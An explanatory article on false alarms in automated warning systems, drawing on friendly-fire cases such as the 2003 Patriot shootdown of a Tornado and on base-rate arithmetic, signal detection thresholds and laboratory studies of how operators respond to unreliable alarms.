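# False Alarms in Automated Warning Systems and the Human Judgement That Catches Them

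## How a warning system can misread its surroundings

An automated warning system monitors part of the world through sensors and alerts an operator when the readings match a pattern that its designers linked with danger. Armed forces use such systems to look for aircraft and missiles, hospitals to look for patients whose condition is worsening, and airlines and power plants to look for failing machines. An alert signals that a threat or fault may be present, and a false alarm is an alert when neither is. Broken equipment causes some false alarms. Others come from working equipment whose rules do not fit the situation, and then much depends on whether the operator notices the mismatch.

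On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery, a ground unit that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait as it returned to base. The battery's radar had correctly detected something coming down towards it, but its computer classed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. Both of the Tornado's crew died, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of the British inquiry.

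### From radar echo to missile launch

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes from targets. Birds, rain, waves and electronic noise also produce signals, so the software reports only those above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold lets the radar detect fainter targets but fills the screen with clutter.

One echo gives little more than a position. When echoes from successive sweeps line up, the software joins them into a track, which records one object's position, speed, course and, eventually, assigned identity. Errors can enter at this stage because bad weather can produce a string of echoes that looks like a moving object. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a rule that crews of Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defence system, can switch on to delete tracks that look like such clutter.

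The system then has to classify the track, which it does largely by behaviour. Patriot's software uses speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. An anti-radiation missile dives fast towards a radar, and a jet descending towards an airfield near that radar may do something similar for a while. The British inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the Patriot crew had waited.

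Identification friend or foe (IFF) adds a coded radio exchange. According to the US Navy training manual *Identification Equipment*, the ship or battery sends a signal towards the object, a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically, and the reply puts a coded symbol on the radar display. IFF has several modes, which can run together or alone. All coalition aircraft in the Iraq war used Mode 1, which is unencrypted. Mode 4 is encrypted. Asia Times reports that its codes change once a day, while those of its successor, Mode 5, change every few seconds.

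Despite its name, IFF can identify only friends. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply could mean that the aircraft is hostile, its transponder has failed, its crew has set the wrong code, or the unit interrogating it lacks the right codes. Two of these problems affected the Tornado. Its IFF had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the cockpit did not indicate, and the Patriot battery had working Mode 4 equipment but no Mode 1 codes. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), which discusses the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, makes the general point that a missing reply is not reason enough to fire. Western procedures call for visual identification when other means cannot establish what an aircraft is, which is sometimes possible for a fighter pilot but not for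 a missile crew looking at a radar screen at night.

US doctrine therefore allows several ways to identify an aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) separates positive identification from procedural identification. Positive identification uses direct evidence, such as an IFF reply, a sighting, or a secure voice report that matches the radar contact. Procedural identification is based on the aircraft's conduct. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed height, heading, corridor and time counts as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. A logic tree combines the evidence and sorts each track as friendly, hostile, unknown or neutral. Crews may also extend one aircraft's identity to others flying with it, which the doctrine likens to "guilt by association".

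Other units can supply information that a single radar lacks. American ships, aircraft and ground units share their tracks over data links such as Link 16, and friendly aircraft can also report their own position and identity. Software then has to determine whether a track from a distant ship and one from the local radar belong to the same object. If it fails to match them, the local track can lose the friendly label that the distant one carries. If it matches them wrongly, it can label an enemy as friendly or a friend as hostile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that in 2003 the links and the matching fell far short of what people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The battery that shot down the Tornado was more isolated than most because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it reached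 headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The operator sees all of this as a symbol on a screen. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. It did not show how weak the evidence for that classification was. Most of the evidence came from one source, because a single Patriot radar handles detection, classification, identification and tracking, according to the Army manual *FM 44-100-2*.

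The operator's next options depend on the system's mode. Kahn and colleagues describe much the same levels of automation for Patriot and Aegis. In manual identification, a person weighs the evidence and assigns the identity. In semi-automatic engagement, the computer picks out threats and a person orders the shot. In automatic engagement, the computer fires at anything that meets the set conditions, and a person can only stop it. In their doctrine, the Joint Chiefs accept automatic identification because it saves work and time in a crowded sky, but they warn of mistaken identity and friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

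Doctrine also separates the authority to label a track hostile from the authority to shoot at it. Self-defence involves fewer steps, because every unit commander keeps the right to respond to an attack. The Tornado's label mattered so much because Patriot units had no assigned task of shooting down aircraft in that war, as the Defense Science Board noted, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Once the computer had classified the Tornado as one of these missiles, the rules permitted a shot, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The Army has since required manual mode against aircraft, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, though crews still typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This change might not have saved the Tornado, because the computer had not classified it as an aircraft.

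### Four outcomes, and two sources of error

Whatever the system, each case it examines ends in one of four ways.

| | Threat present | No threat present |
|---|---|---|
| System gives an alert | Hit | False alarm |
| System stays silent | Miss | Correct silence |

Lowering the threshold for an alert reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both at once requires better evidence, from a sharper sensor or another source. The share of alerts that are true, called the predictive value, also depends on the base rate, which is how often real threats occur among all the cases the system examines. When threats are very rare, even a good detector can have a low predictive value.

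Commanders as well as engineers move the threshold. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine gives the example of many aircraft and cruise missiles attacking at once, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction. A commander may then accept less certain identification, and a greater risk of friendly fire, so that no attacker gets through. This choice can be defensible during the attack, but it is a poor one if the setting stays in place after the danger has passed.

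A false alarm can start with a broken sensor or a misread context. If the same events would trigger the alert again even with every part of the warning system working perfectly, the system misread its surroundings; otherwise, the equipment was at fault. By this test, the Tornado case was mostly a misreading, because the broken transponder was in the aircraft, and an air defence system has to cope with failed transponders. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the transponder for the misidentification. The British inquiry counted it as one of eight contributory factors, alongside the classification rules and the crew's training. The British reading is more useful here, since a rule that can classify an aircraft as an incoming missile because its transponder failed has a weakness of its own. The case is not purely a misreading,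 however, because the battery was missing its Mode 1 codes.

The two sources of error often make each other worse. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its crew had mistaken for an anti-ship missile. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. An operator who thinks the IFF is working will take a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, when they could discount it if they knew about the fault.

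Warning systems misread their context in a handful of recurring ways:

- Real threats may be rare. In 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, by the Defense Science Board's count, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles.
- Friendly or civilian traffic may fill the sky. In the same 30 days coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, which made millions of chances to mistake a friend.
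- A harmless natural or scientific event may look like an attack. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches, and in 1995 Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile.
- Test data may pass for live data. In 1979 an exercise scenario appeared as a Soviet attack on the working screens of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command.
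- The rules may belong to a different war. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world when the crews faced only Iraq's.

A single alert can involve several of these problems. The broad criteria and the crowded sky did more harm together than either would have done alone.

### How operators go wrong

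An operator responds to a system's silence as well as to its alerts. Compliance means acting as if a threat is present when the system gives an alert, and reliance means acting as if all is well when it is silent. Neither is a mistake in itself, and both save time and attention when the system is good. Levels of compliance and reliance can differ in the same operator. For example, a nurse who hurries to every alarm from a heart monitor but still looks in on the patient when the monitor is quiet shows high compliance and low reliance.

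Repeated false alarms can lead people to respond to later alerts more slowly or not at all. This is called the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy. Some of this is reasonable, because an alarm that is nearly always wrong deserves less haste. The danger is that people may also respond too late to the rare true alert, or ignore it.

Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, including when the output is wrong. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit of rejecting a machine's advice when it is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, it does not require a history of false alarms. A person may distrust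 a machine on first using it, or after seeing it make a single mistake.

An operator can believe a false alarm, as the Patriot crew did, or dismiss a true warning, as an American officer in Hawaii did on the morning of 7 December 1941. Radar operators reported a large formation approaching, but the officer was expecting American bombers from the mainland and told them not to worry. The formation was the first wave of the attack on Pearl Harbor. No computer took part, but operators of automated systems still have to decide whether to believe an alert.

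Distrust of the machine can also lead people to act on a threat that is not there. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Telling operators to doubt the machine more would not have helped, because its data were correct.

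### What the operator may know

An operator may know things that the software has no input for, such as that a strike force is due home in the next half hour, that the enemy owns few missiles of the type on the screen, that a training exercise is under way, or that the IFF set has been giving trouble all week. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss judged that a wider picture of the air operation would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. Their training had given them little practice at such reasoning, since it dealt with generic threats instead of Iraqi ones and did not concentrate on spotting false alarms.

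This knowledge helps only if it is true and arrives in time. The officer in Hawaii had context that misled him, and so did the Gettysburg's crew. They believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), so an unknown track near the carrier looked more dangerous than it was. A safer check is independent confirmation, which is evidence from a source that does not share the first source's causes of error. A controller who has just spoken to the pilot can provide it, but a second screen fed by the same radar cannot.

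## What probability theory says about alerts when real threats are rare

An operator looking at an alert wants to know how likely it is that the threat is real. Tests of a warning system usually measure how often it gives an alert when a threat is present and how often it gives one when there is none. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the probability the operator wants from these two rates, but it also requires the base rate, which is how often a threat is present.

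### Bayes' rule for alerts

Call the base rate b. The detection rate, d, is the share of real threats that set off an alert, and the false alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that do. Out of everything the system examines, a fraction b × d will be threats that set off an alert, and a fraction (1 − b) × f will be harmless cases that set one off. The predictive value is the true alerts divided by all the alerts:

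predictive value = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A false alarm rate of 1% means that one harmless case in a hundred sets off an alert, not that one alert in a hundred is false. When threats are rare, nearly all the alerts can be false at that rate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives a medical example in which a test is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. Psychologists call the mistake of ignoring the base rate the base-rate fallacy.

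Axelsson was writing about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagines a small installation that each day logs a million records and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the software caught every break-in, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would leave only 66% of its alerts true. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be true. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, catching 70% of break-ins instead of all of them only reduces the share of true alerts from 66% to 58%. Several real detectors whose test results Axelsson collected had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for such an installation.

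*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) had already made the same argument about devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Collisions are so rare that even if a device had a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate, most of its alarms would be false.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

This air defence example uses the Defense Science Board's figures for the 2003 Iraq war, which were nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 friendly sorties. The false alarm rates in the table are assumed for illustration. The example also assumes that the system detects all nine missiles and judges each sortie once.

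| Assumed false alarm rate | False alarms | True alerts | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 sorties | 0.4 | 9 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |

Even in the bottom row, the system classifies 99% of friendly flights correctly and detects every missile. It would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, but in this war 98% of its alerts would have been false.

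The table probably overstates the predictive value, because one sortie can pass several batteries and each radar looks at it many times. One million observations would be a low figure for that war. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per observation, they would produce 100 false alarms to nine true alerts, for a predictive value of 8% instead of 69%. A quoted false alarm rate therefore means little unless it is clear whether the rate is per observation, per aircraft or per day.

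The odds of a threat after an alert equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, d ÷ f, which is how many times more likely the system is to give an alert for a threat than for a harmless case. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses this to calculate the minimum ratio a detector needs. For at least half of all alerts to be true, the ratio must be at least as large as the odds against a threat, and for 90% it must be at least nine times those odds. In the Iraq example, the odds against a threat are about 4,556 to 1, so the ratio must be at least about 4,556 for half of alerts to be true and about 41,000 for 90%.

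Pollanen was writing about tools that flag defendants as likely to commit violence while awaiting trial. At a base rate of 3%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 32 for half its flags to be right, and existing tools have ratios of roughly two to six. The result applies to any yes-or-no classification, including one made by a person. It is Bayes' rule rearranged, and Pollanen acknowledges that epidemiologists have long known the relationship. The proof that recalibration cannot overcome this limit is more useful here. Recalibrating means rescaling a system's scores to match observed frequencies, without changing how the cases are ranked. A Patriot display that read "18% likely to be a missile" would give the crew far more information than a plain missile symbol, but the system would be no better at distinguishing missiles from jets.

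Days without alerts give an operator almost no evidence about whether the detector works. Of the 41,009 objects in the example, 41,000 are harmless, so a system with its alerts switched off would still be right about 99.98% of them.

### Where to set the threshold

Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms but increases misses, so someone has to decide where to set it. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s, provides a method that treats the quality of the evidence separately from the threshold for acting on it.

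Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use the eye disease glaucoma to show why diagnostic cutoffs produce errors. In their example, pressure readings run from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some cases and wrongly diagnose some healthy people. Because the readings overlap, no cutoff eliminates both errors.

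Sensitivity measures how far apart the evidence from harmless cases and the evidence from threats lie. In the usual model, the two sets of evidence form bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations.

The best threshold comes from comparing two expected losses. For a given track, staying silent does harm only if the threat is real, so the expected loss is the probability of a threat times the cost of a miss. An alert does harm only if there is no threat, so its expected loss is the probability of no threat times the cost of a false alarm. The alert is the better choice when the odds of a threat exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Since those odds depend on both the base rate and the evidence, the system should give an alert when:

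likelihood ratio of the evidence > odds against a threat × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here the likelihood ratio is how many times more often a real threat produces the readings on a particular track than a harmless object does. Each cost is how much more harm the wrong response does than the right one. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses an example in which one object in five is a target, so the odds against a target are 4 to 1, and the cost ratio is two-thirds. The best threshold is then 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7.

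Suppose that missing a missile is ten times as bad as a false alarm. In a mass attack with as many missiles as friendly aircraft in the sky, the odds against a threat are 1 to 1 and the best threshold is 0.1. The system should then give an alert unless the evidence favours a friendly aircraft by more than ten to one. With nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights, the best threshold is about 456. The evidence now has to be some 4,500 times stronger, although the radar and the relative harm of the two errors are the same.

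The next table shows what happens when a battery uses each threshold in each setting. It assumes the bell-curve model with a d′ of 5, which is generous, since Douer and Meyer's calculations cover values from 0.6 to 3.

| | Threshold of 0.1 | Threshold of 456 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass attack: 100 missiles, 100 friendly aircraft | 2 false alarms, 0.2 misses | 0.01 false alarms, 10 misses |
| Mostly friendly traffic: 9 missiles, 41,000 flights | 850 false alarms, 0.01 misses | 4 false alarms, 0.9 misses |

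A threshold of 0.1 works well in the mass attack. Among friendly traffic, the same threshold produces about 850 false alarms for nine missiles, a predictive value of 1%. Raising the threshold to 456 removes nearly all of those false alarms, but about one missile in ten gets through without an alert. A commander who feared chemical warheads might refuse to accept that loss. If a miss were 4,556 times as bad as a false alarm, that ratio would cancel out the odds against a missile, and the best threshold would be 1.

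The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. Sending soldiers to a shelter for ten minutes does little harm, but firing a missile at the track may kill a friendly crew. Swets and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds when several actions are possible, so that weak evidence prompts a closer look and only strong evidence prompts the drastic step. American missile warning works somewhat like this, judging by a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in a war zone, the instruction prioritizes speed and allows more false reports, because flight times are short and the warning serves mainly to get people under cover. For warning of a nuclear attack on North America, it requires unambiguous information. The instruction also states that operators can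 adjust the rate of false reports but "can never" eliminate them.

### What a second detector adds

In an invented system, the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there would be on average one attack and 100 false alarms, so an alert has about a 1% chance of being true. Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly raise this predictive value.

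If a second detector has the same rates and its false alarms are independent of the first's, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, or an average of 0.1 times in 274 years. When both give an alert, the chance of a real attack is about 91%. A system that waits for both detectors will miss slightly more attacks, 2% instead of 1%.

All of this assumes that the detectors' errors are independent. Suppose that one false alarm in ten has a cause that triggers both detectors, such as test data in a computer that handles both their signals. Joint false alarms now happen about once in 10,000 days, or ten times in the 274 years, compared with one real attack. The chance that a double alert is true drops from 91% to about 9%. Adding a third detector with the same weakness would leave it at about 9%, because the shared cause would trigger all three.

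A double alert is more likely to be true than false only if fewer than about one false alarm in 110 has a shared cause. Nobody could establish that by keeping records, because at one false alarm every 1,000 days, collecting 110 would take 300 years. The evidence for independence has to come mainly from how the sensors and everything connected to them work.

American nuclear warning relies on such an argument. Hayes describes its requirement for "dual phenomenology", which means detecting an attack through two different physical effects. Satellites pick up the heat of a launch, and ground radars pick up the missile in flight. Sunlight on clouds might falsely trigger an infrared sensor but would not produce a radar echo. However, the two kinds of sensor can share computers, communication lines and staff, and a failure in any of these could affect both.

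In the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair and write that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence in an attack. This kind of confirmation is more troubling because intelligence would already point towards war in a crisis, so a false alarm from one type of sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. Planners even considered counting an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

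Political tension affects the probability that an alert is true. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack in the invented example from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a single alert would be about 50% likely to be true instead of 1%, though 50% is still far from high confidence. But tension should be counted only in the base rate, because it isn't evidence of whether a missile or a faulty sensor produced today's signal. Anyone who raises the base rate because of a crisis and then also counts the crisis as confirmation uses the same evidence twice, which Swets and colleagues warn distorts the estimate.

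Waiting is another way to get more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an intelligence analyst who must repeatedly decide whether to alert a superior or wait. The analyst updates the probability of an attack as signals arrive, accounting for dependence between signals and the credibility of their sources, then weighs the harm of a false alert against that of a warning that comes too late for a response. Applied to Pearl Harbor, the model treats the Japanese fleet's radio silence as strong evidence, which analysts at the time misread. A missile crew faces the same choice with much less time. For the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, seeing a few more seconds of the flight path might have been more useful than reading the same symbol again.

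### What the operator adds

In this calculation, an operator is one more detector. Operators change the odds that an alert is real when they draw on evidence the machine lacks, but not when they only read the machine's label and agree with it.

In the row of the first table with 41 false alarms and nine missiles, a suspect track has an 18% chance of being a missile. If the crew can call every suspect track by radio and 90% of friendly aircraft answer, the calls clear about 37 of the 41 aircraft. Nine of the remaining 13 tracks are missiles, so the chance rises to 69%, as it would if the machine's false alarm rate were cut tenfold. But if an electrical fault has silenced both the transponder and the radio in half of the 41 aircraft, about 23 friendly aircraft fail to answer and the chance rises to only 29%. The operator's check has the same weakness as the two detectors with a shared cause,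 because the fault that triggers the false alarm also prevents the aircraft from answering.

In theory, a person who correctly weighs the alert and the extra evidence should do at least as well on average as the alert alone. People often do worse. In an experiment reported in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), students who saw both an image and an automated cue were less accurate than the cue alone.

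Douer and Meyer's model gives a way to measure how much of the outcome comes from the human. They imagine a weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or not, while a person makes the final decision to fire. Their measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty: it is zero when an outcome is certain and one bit when it is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. The human's share of responsibility is:

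responsibility = uncertainty about the outcome once the machine's label is known ÷ uncertainty about the outcome beforehand

An operator who always follows the label scores 0, because the decision can be predicted from the label. One whose decisions are unrelated to the label scores 1. If the machine labels half of all objects as targets and the operator overrides one in ten labels of each kind, the score is 0.47.

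To see what operators would contribute at their best, Douer and Meyer assumed a perfectly rational one who knows how good the machine is, weighs the possible outcomes as its designers do, and has evidence independent of the machine's. The human share then depends mainly on the ratio of the machine's sensitivity to the human's. The share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40 to 60% if both sensitivities are high and 60 to 80% if both are low. A rational operator of a much better machine nearly always follows its suggestions, even with full authority to refuse. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not by itself give that person any real influence, although they may still be blamed.

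The human share is larger when the operator and the machine weigh the consequences of errors differently. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share is under 10% when their thresholds are similar. It is 40 to 50% when the thresholds differ more than tenfold, because the operator then has good reason to discount advice based on someone else's priorities.

The score measures an operator's influence whether or not that influence does any good, so an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1. It is also an average over all cases. Someone who approves thousands of correct labels and stops one shot at a friendly airliner would score near zero, yet that one decision might be the whole reason for having a person there. The model leaves out time, so it gives the same score to a person who must approve each shot and to one who can only veto it,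 though these are very different jobs when there is a minute or less to act. It also assumes that the operator has independent evidence, which overstates the score of an operator whose only information comes from the machine's own radar.

### Numbers that nobody has

Each of these calculations needs a base rate, but for the gravest threats there is hardly any record from which to estimate one. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* raises this problem for American nuclear warning, where the probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence for them. Suppose the invented system has run for 60 years without an attack. If the daily chance of attack were 1 in 10,000, there would still be about one chance in nine of going that long without one. If it were 1 in 10 million, 60 years without an attack would be almost certain. The record is therefore consistent with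 both figures. Yet if two independent detectors both signalled an attack, they would be 99% likely to be right in the first case and 9% in the second.

Bayes' rule takes the detection rate as given, but an attacker who learns what sets off an alert will try to avoid it or find another way in. Dillon, Burns and John (2018) met this problem when they modelled airport security in *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis*, since an attacker stopped at the passenger checkpoint might turn to checked baggage or an insider. Attackers can also exploit false alarms. Axelsson cites burglars' advice, in print by 1948, to break in while a building is in normal use, because the guards will then be used to false alarms. In 2012, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, ignored an alert set off by three peace activists because the site had hundreds of false alarms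 a month, though the activists apparently hadn't planned to take advantage of this. Tests with mock intruders could have given a fair estimate of how often the sensors at such a site work, but the chance that a guard will dismiss the alert is much harder to estimate, as Dillon and colleagues point out.

The harm from each kind of error is even harder to estimate. Dillon and colleagues found that experts held widely different but reasonable views of what another terrorist attack on an airliner would do to the economy. In nuclear warning, a false alarm could start a war by mistake and a miss could leave a country unable to respond, and neither harm can be estimated from markets or past events. Even when the harm is familiar, people weigh it differently. A battery crew who think a missile is heading for them will not judge a miss the same way as a pilot flying home. The system still needs a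 threshold, and any threshold implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the air defence example, a battery that uses a threshold of 456 is treating a missed missile as ten times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone decided that it should.

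## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to false alarms

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is true, but people can respond to the same probability in different ways. In most psychology experiments on these responses, a participant works on a main task that needs steady attention, such as keeping a cursor on a moving target or doing timed arithmetic, while an automated alarm monitors a second task. Each time the alarm sounds, the participant has to decide whether to leave the main task and respond.

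Experimenters fix in advance how many faults occur, how many alarms are false and how many faults the alarm misses. Nobody has this control over error rates in a working air defence battery. The experimenters measure how often and how fast people respond to the alarm, and how well they perform the main task. Performance on the main task usually drops if people keep checking the second task while the alarm is silent.

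### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, tested 138 students at the University of Central Florida with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered alarms in roughly the proportion they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, published the same result as a journal article.

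Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy if both kinds of error are equally bad and nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers them all is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The gap is the same when 25% are true, except that the better strategy is then to ignore every alarm. Matching would still catch some real faults in that case, which may appeal to people who are uneasy about ignoring all alarms.

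False alarms can also slow people down. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how response time varied with the share of warnings that were true. Most responses were quick when that share was at least 39%, according to a summary by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. At 25%, the lowest share in the experiment, people clearly shifted to slow responses.

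Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments of their own, with 256 students in all, in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. The students' main task was to work out how much of each chemical to order. An alarm system also checked about six containers of finished product a minute, showing a red light to signal a faulty one and a green light to signal a good one. Students had five seconds to send each container for reworking or let it pass. A correct decision earned two points, and either kind of error lost two.

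In every group, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and gave a false alarm for 40% of good ones. Only the base rate of faulty containers differed, from 5% in one group to 81% in another, and this raised the predictive value of a red light from 10% to 90%. The students practised on 100 containers and then saw a table of the alarm's hits, misses and false alarms, so ignorance of its record cannot explain much of what they did.

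In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. For 21 of them, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, and 16 of these students answered nearly every alarm. For the other 35, half of the alarms or fewer were true. Of these students, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

The group averages showed almost perfect matching, but individual students behaved very differently from one another. In the group with 30% true alarms, five students answered 47% of alarms on average, one answered nearly all, and the other five ignored nearly all. Together they answered about 30%. Bliss classified students individually, so averaging does not explain the earlier result, but matching was much less common in this experiment.

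Ignoring the alarms was the best choice for these students when fewer than half were true. In the 30% group, a student who ignored every alarm would be right 70% of the time, while one who answered a random 47% of them would be right only about 51% of the time. Students in the groups with fewer true alarms also completed more chemical orders because they spent less time on the alarms.

This cry-wolf effect is a sensible response to the points on offer, but it would be dangerous where misses do more harm. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, it would be better to answer whenever more than one alarm in 11 (about 9%) was true. The students who ignored alarms when 10% of them were true would then have been wrong.

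### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 students could check an alarm by opening a menu and looking at an image of the container's heat distribution, which always showed whether the alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their orders. Manzey and colleagues expected students to check most when half the alarms were true, because uncertainty was greatest then, and to ignore alarms when 90% of them were false.

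Students checked most alarms even when only 10% were true, and nobody in that group ignored 90% or more of them. Checking became less common only when 90% of alarms were true, and many students then responded to alarms without checking them. They would accept a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of letting a faulty one through, although both errors lost them two points.

Students made more accurate decisions when the alarms were less reliable, because they checked those alarms more carefully. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, and on 87% when 90% were true. The extra checking hurt their performance on the main task. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students completed about 19% fewer orders than similar groups had in the first experiment.

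In the third experiment, 60 new students had to inspect both temperature and pressure, which made checking harder and lengthened it to about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less than before, but the pattern was the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of alarms. The fourth experiment went back to the eight-second check and gave another 60 students an additional task, changing the coolant in parts of the plant. This had a larger effect, as the table shows.

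| Share of alarms that were true | Usual response with no check available | Usual response with an 8-second check | Usual response with the check and an extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore | Check | Check |
| 50% | Divided | Check | Check |
| 70% | Answer | Check | Answer without checking |
| 90% | Answer | Answer without checking | Answer without checking |

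The longer check explained about 3% of the variation in how often students checked alarms, and the extra task about 13%. These figures are partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. They do not prove that workload matters more than effort in general, because the two changes were not clearly equal in size. The result agrees with work by Bliss and Dunn, who found in 2000 that a heavier workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect.

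This suggests that giving an air defence crew a way to check alerts may not be enough. A crew with one suspect track and a working radio will probably call the aircraft, but a crew handling several tracks at once may go back to trusting or dismissing the symbol on the screen. Calling is also a weaker check than the students had, because a friendly aircraft may not answer.

### Whether false alarms also weaken reliance

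The experiments so far deal mainly with compliance, and relying on a system when it gives no warning may work differently. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer suggested that the two might be separate kinds of trust. Participants partly adjusted to how good the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. They found these especially hard to ignore when the display merged the warning with the data it referred to, much as a radar screen merges a track with its label.

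In 2004, Meyer developed the idea into an account of how a rational operator would behave. Such an operator would decide whether to act on an alert based on the share of alerts that are true, and whether to trust the system's silence based on the share of silences that are safe. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance with alerts, and misses only reliance on silence.

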